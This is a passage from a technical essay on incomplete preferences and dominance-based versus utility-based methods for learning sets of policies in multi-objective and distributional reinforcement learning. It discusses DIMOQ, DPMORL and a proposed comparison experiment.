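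*Why Not Subagents?* argues more broadly that an agent with incomplete preferences can commit in advance to a more complete ranking and do strictly better by its original preferences. For example, an agent that holds Z and refuses to swap it for X or Y, because its preferences don't rank Z against either, would do better by committing to the coin toss. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* defends incomplete preferences with a choice rule meant to prevent such losses without completing them. Such a rule would also have to reject Z if the coin toss were available.

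The case for keeping Z starts with people who do not maximise expected utility. Suppose somebody scores a lottery by the average of its 0.4 and 0.9 quantiles. X and Y each score 1, and Z scores 1.5. This score never ranks a lottery below one that it first-order dominates, so Z is within reach of a scalar objective after all, just not an expected utility. (One can construct such a score for any first-order non-dominated option. Minus the sum of quantile gaps by which a candidate falls behind Z is zero for Z and negative for every option that doesn't dominate it. But to train on that, one would have to know Z already.)

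The coin toss between X and Y also scores 1.5, so this person could randomise instead of choosing Z, but only if they will stick to the result. Once the coin lands, they hold either X or Y, each worth 1 to them, and would want to swap it for Z.

It is unclear how many people actually prefer mixtures. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2017) models people who randomise on purpose because they have several utilities and act cautiously. People in experiments often choose mixtures, which expected utility never strictly favours. But *Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney, 2026) found that less than 15% of observations fitted convex preferences, which would make a mixture attractive in itself. The rest may reflect noise or people's doubt about their own preferences, and neither is much of a reason to keep Z.

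A more practical reason is that the available options can change. If X becomes unavailable, Z is the best remaining option for everyone with t above 0.6. If Y becomes unavailable, Z is best for everyone with t below 0.4. Someone preparing a list of policies for later use may therefore want to keep Z as a spare.

### Learning a set of policies

*Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making*, by Röpke and colleagues, gives the user a set of policies to choose from when a task has more than one reward. One policy "distributionally dominates" another if its joint distribution function is nowhere higher than the other's and at least one of its rewards, taken alone, strictly first-order dominates the same reward under the other policy. The distributional undominated set contains every policy that no other policy dominates. The convex distributional undominated set is smaller because it also leaves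 out policies dominated by a mixture of other policies.

Röpke and colleagues motivate their undominated set with a patient who wants both an effective treatment and comfort, and who values each outcome at its effectiveness score times its comfort score. Plan A gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal chance, and plan B always gives (0.45, 0.45). A has the higher mean for both, so a method that compares means discards B. But the patient values A at 0 and B at about 0.2. The undominated set keeps both plans. It always includes the Pareto front, the policies whose mean rewards no other policy beats.

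Röpke and colleagues prove, for two rewards, that a dominating policy has strictly higher expected utility for every user to whom more of one reward never makes the other more valuable. This guarantee doesn't cover the patient, who values comfort more when the treatment works, so the method can discard the plan that the patient would choose. ORDO's order similarly leaves out the person who needs both a lock and its key.

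To learn the set, their algorithm DIMOQ stores many reward distributions for each action, combines them over possible next states, and discards dominated ones as it goes. They tested it on random problems with two rewards, five of each size. The last three columns give average shares of the undominated set:

| States | Undominated policies | No mixture dominates | Pareto front | Best for a linear utility |
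|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 96% | 40% | 36% |
| 10 | 372 | 61% | 6% | 3% |
| 15 | 639 | 53% | 3% | 1% |

In the largest problems, almost half of the undominated policies were like Z, in that every user covered by the theorem would prefer some other policy. The shares are rough because DIMOQ merges similar distributions to limit memory use, and random problems have less structure than real ones. The largest problems took 17 hours on average, and few users would want to read through 639 policies.

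Cai, Zhang and colleagues start from utilities instead in *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Under their definition, one policy dominates another only if everyone with a non-decreasing utility agrees, including the patient. They show that maximising a strictly increasing utility gives an undominated policy with several rewards, as it does with one, but not every undominated policy maximises such a utility.

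The DPMORL method first generates utilities as small neural networks with non-negative weights, which makes them non-decreasing, and trains them to differ from one another in value and slope. A small linear term then makes each utility strictly increasing. Next, DPMORL trains one policy per utility. It adds the rewards collected so far to what the policy observes, and uses the change in utility at each step as the policy's training reward. These changes add up to the utility of the final total, so any standard learning algorithm can train the policy.

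The experiments compared 20 policies trained by DPMORL on each of five tasks with sets of 20 from methods based on linear utilities. One measure was the chance that the best policy in a set would satisfy a randomly drawn constraint on the rewards. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, this was 0.76 for DPMORL and 0.47 for the best of the other methods. On HalfCheetah it was 0.82 and 0.64, and on the other three tasks DPMORL led by 0.05 or less. On a measure that rewards high means and low spread, DPMORL scored higher on three tasks and slightly lower on two. These results are good evidence that non-linear utilities find useful policies that linear ones miss, but they are not evidence against searching by dominance, because none of the other methods did that.

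A sample of twenty utilities can also miss policies that some user would want. Let C pay 0, 1 or 2 with chances 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. C is better than both X and Y for every user with t between 0.4 and 0.6, but training only on t = 0.2 and t = 0.8 would produce Y and X. Twenty values of t drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 would miss that range only about 1% of the time. If C's chances were 0.245, 0.5 and 0.255, the range would shrink to 0.49–0.51 and twenty draws would miss it about two-thirds of the time, but no user would lose more than 0.005 in expected utility by not having C. Options that are hard to find by sampling utilities tend to be ones that users would lose little without.

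More recent methods, such as ORDO and the risk-conditioned language model of Liu and colleagues, train one model instead of several. *The comparative statics of dominance* (Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer, 2025) identifies which changes to payoffs are sure to preserve or enlarge the set of options that no mixture dominates. Apart from making payoffs constant, these changes are increasing concave transformations, applied separately in each situation.

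If the situations represent users, the choice of utility function can determine whether a compromise between them is dominated. Suppose one policy gives two users rewards of 1 and 0, another gives them 0 and 1, and a third gives each of them 0.4. Tossing a coin to choose between the first two gives each user an average reward of 0.5, which dominates the third. But if each user's utility is the square root of their reward, the coin toss gives each an expected utility of 0.5, while the third policy gives each 0.63.

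### An experiment that could separate the two approaches

A fair comparison would use tasks small enough to list every available policy and its exact distribution of rewards. One could then mark which non-dominated policies are best for some utility and which, like Z, are best for none. One set of runs would train on 20 varied utilities. The other would use a dominance search, such as Cen and colleagues' method, from 20 starting policies with the same total computation. Both sets would be run twice, once with randomising between policies allowed and once without.

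The test would measure how much new users lose by choosing from each set instead of from all available policies. Some of these users should maximise the expected value of utility functions not used in training, and others should score policies by quantiles.

The theory predicts that, with one reward and no randomising, a first-order search that starts at Z will stay there, so every expected-utility maximiser loses at least 0.05. Randomising makes it possible for the search to leave Z. Over many starts, the dominance search should therefore do no better than utility training for expected-utility users, unless it is the better optimiser. It could do better for quantile users who can't randomise, since they may prefer policies like Z to all others. If it did no better even for them, the extra candidates would have little practical value. The experiment should also record how often each method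 leaves a user worse off than the starting policy did, because only the dominance search is designed to prevent that.
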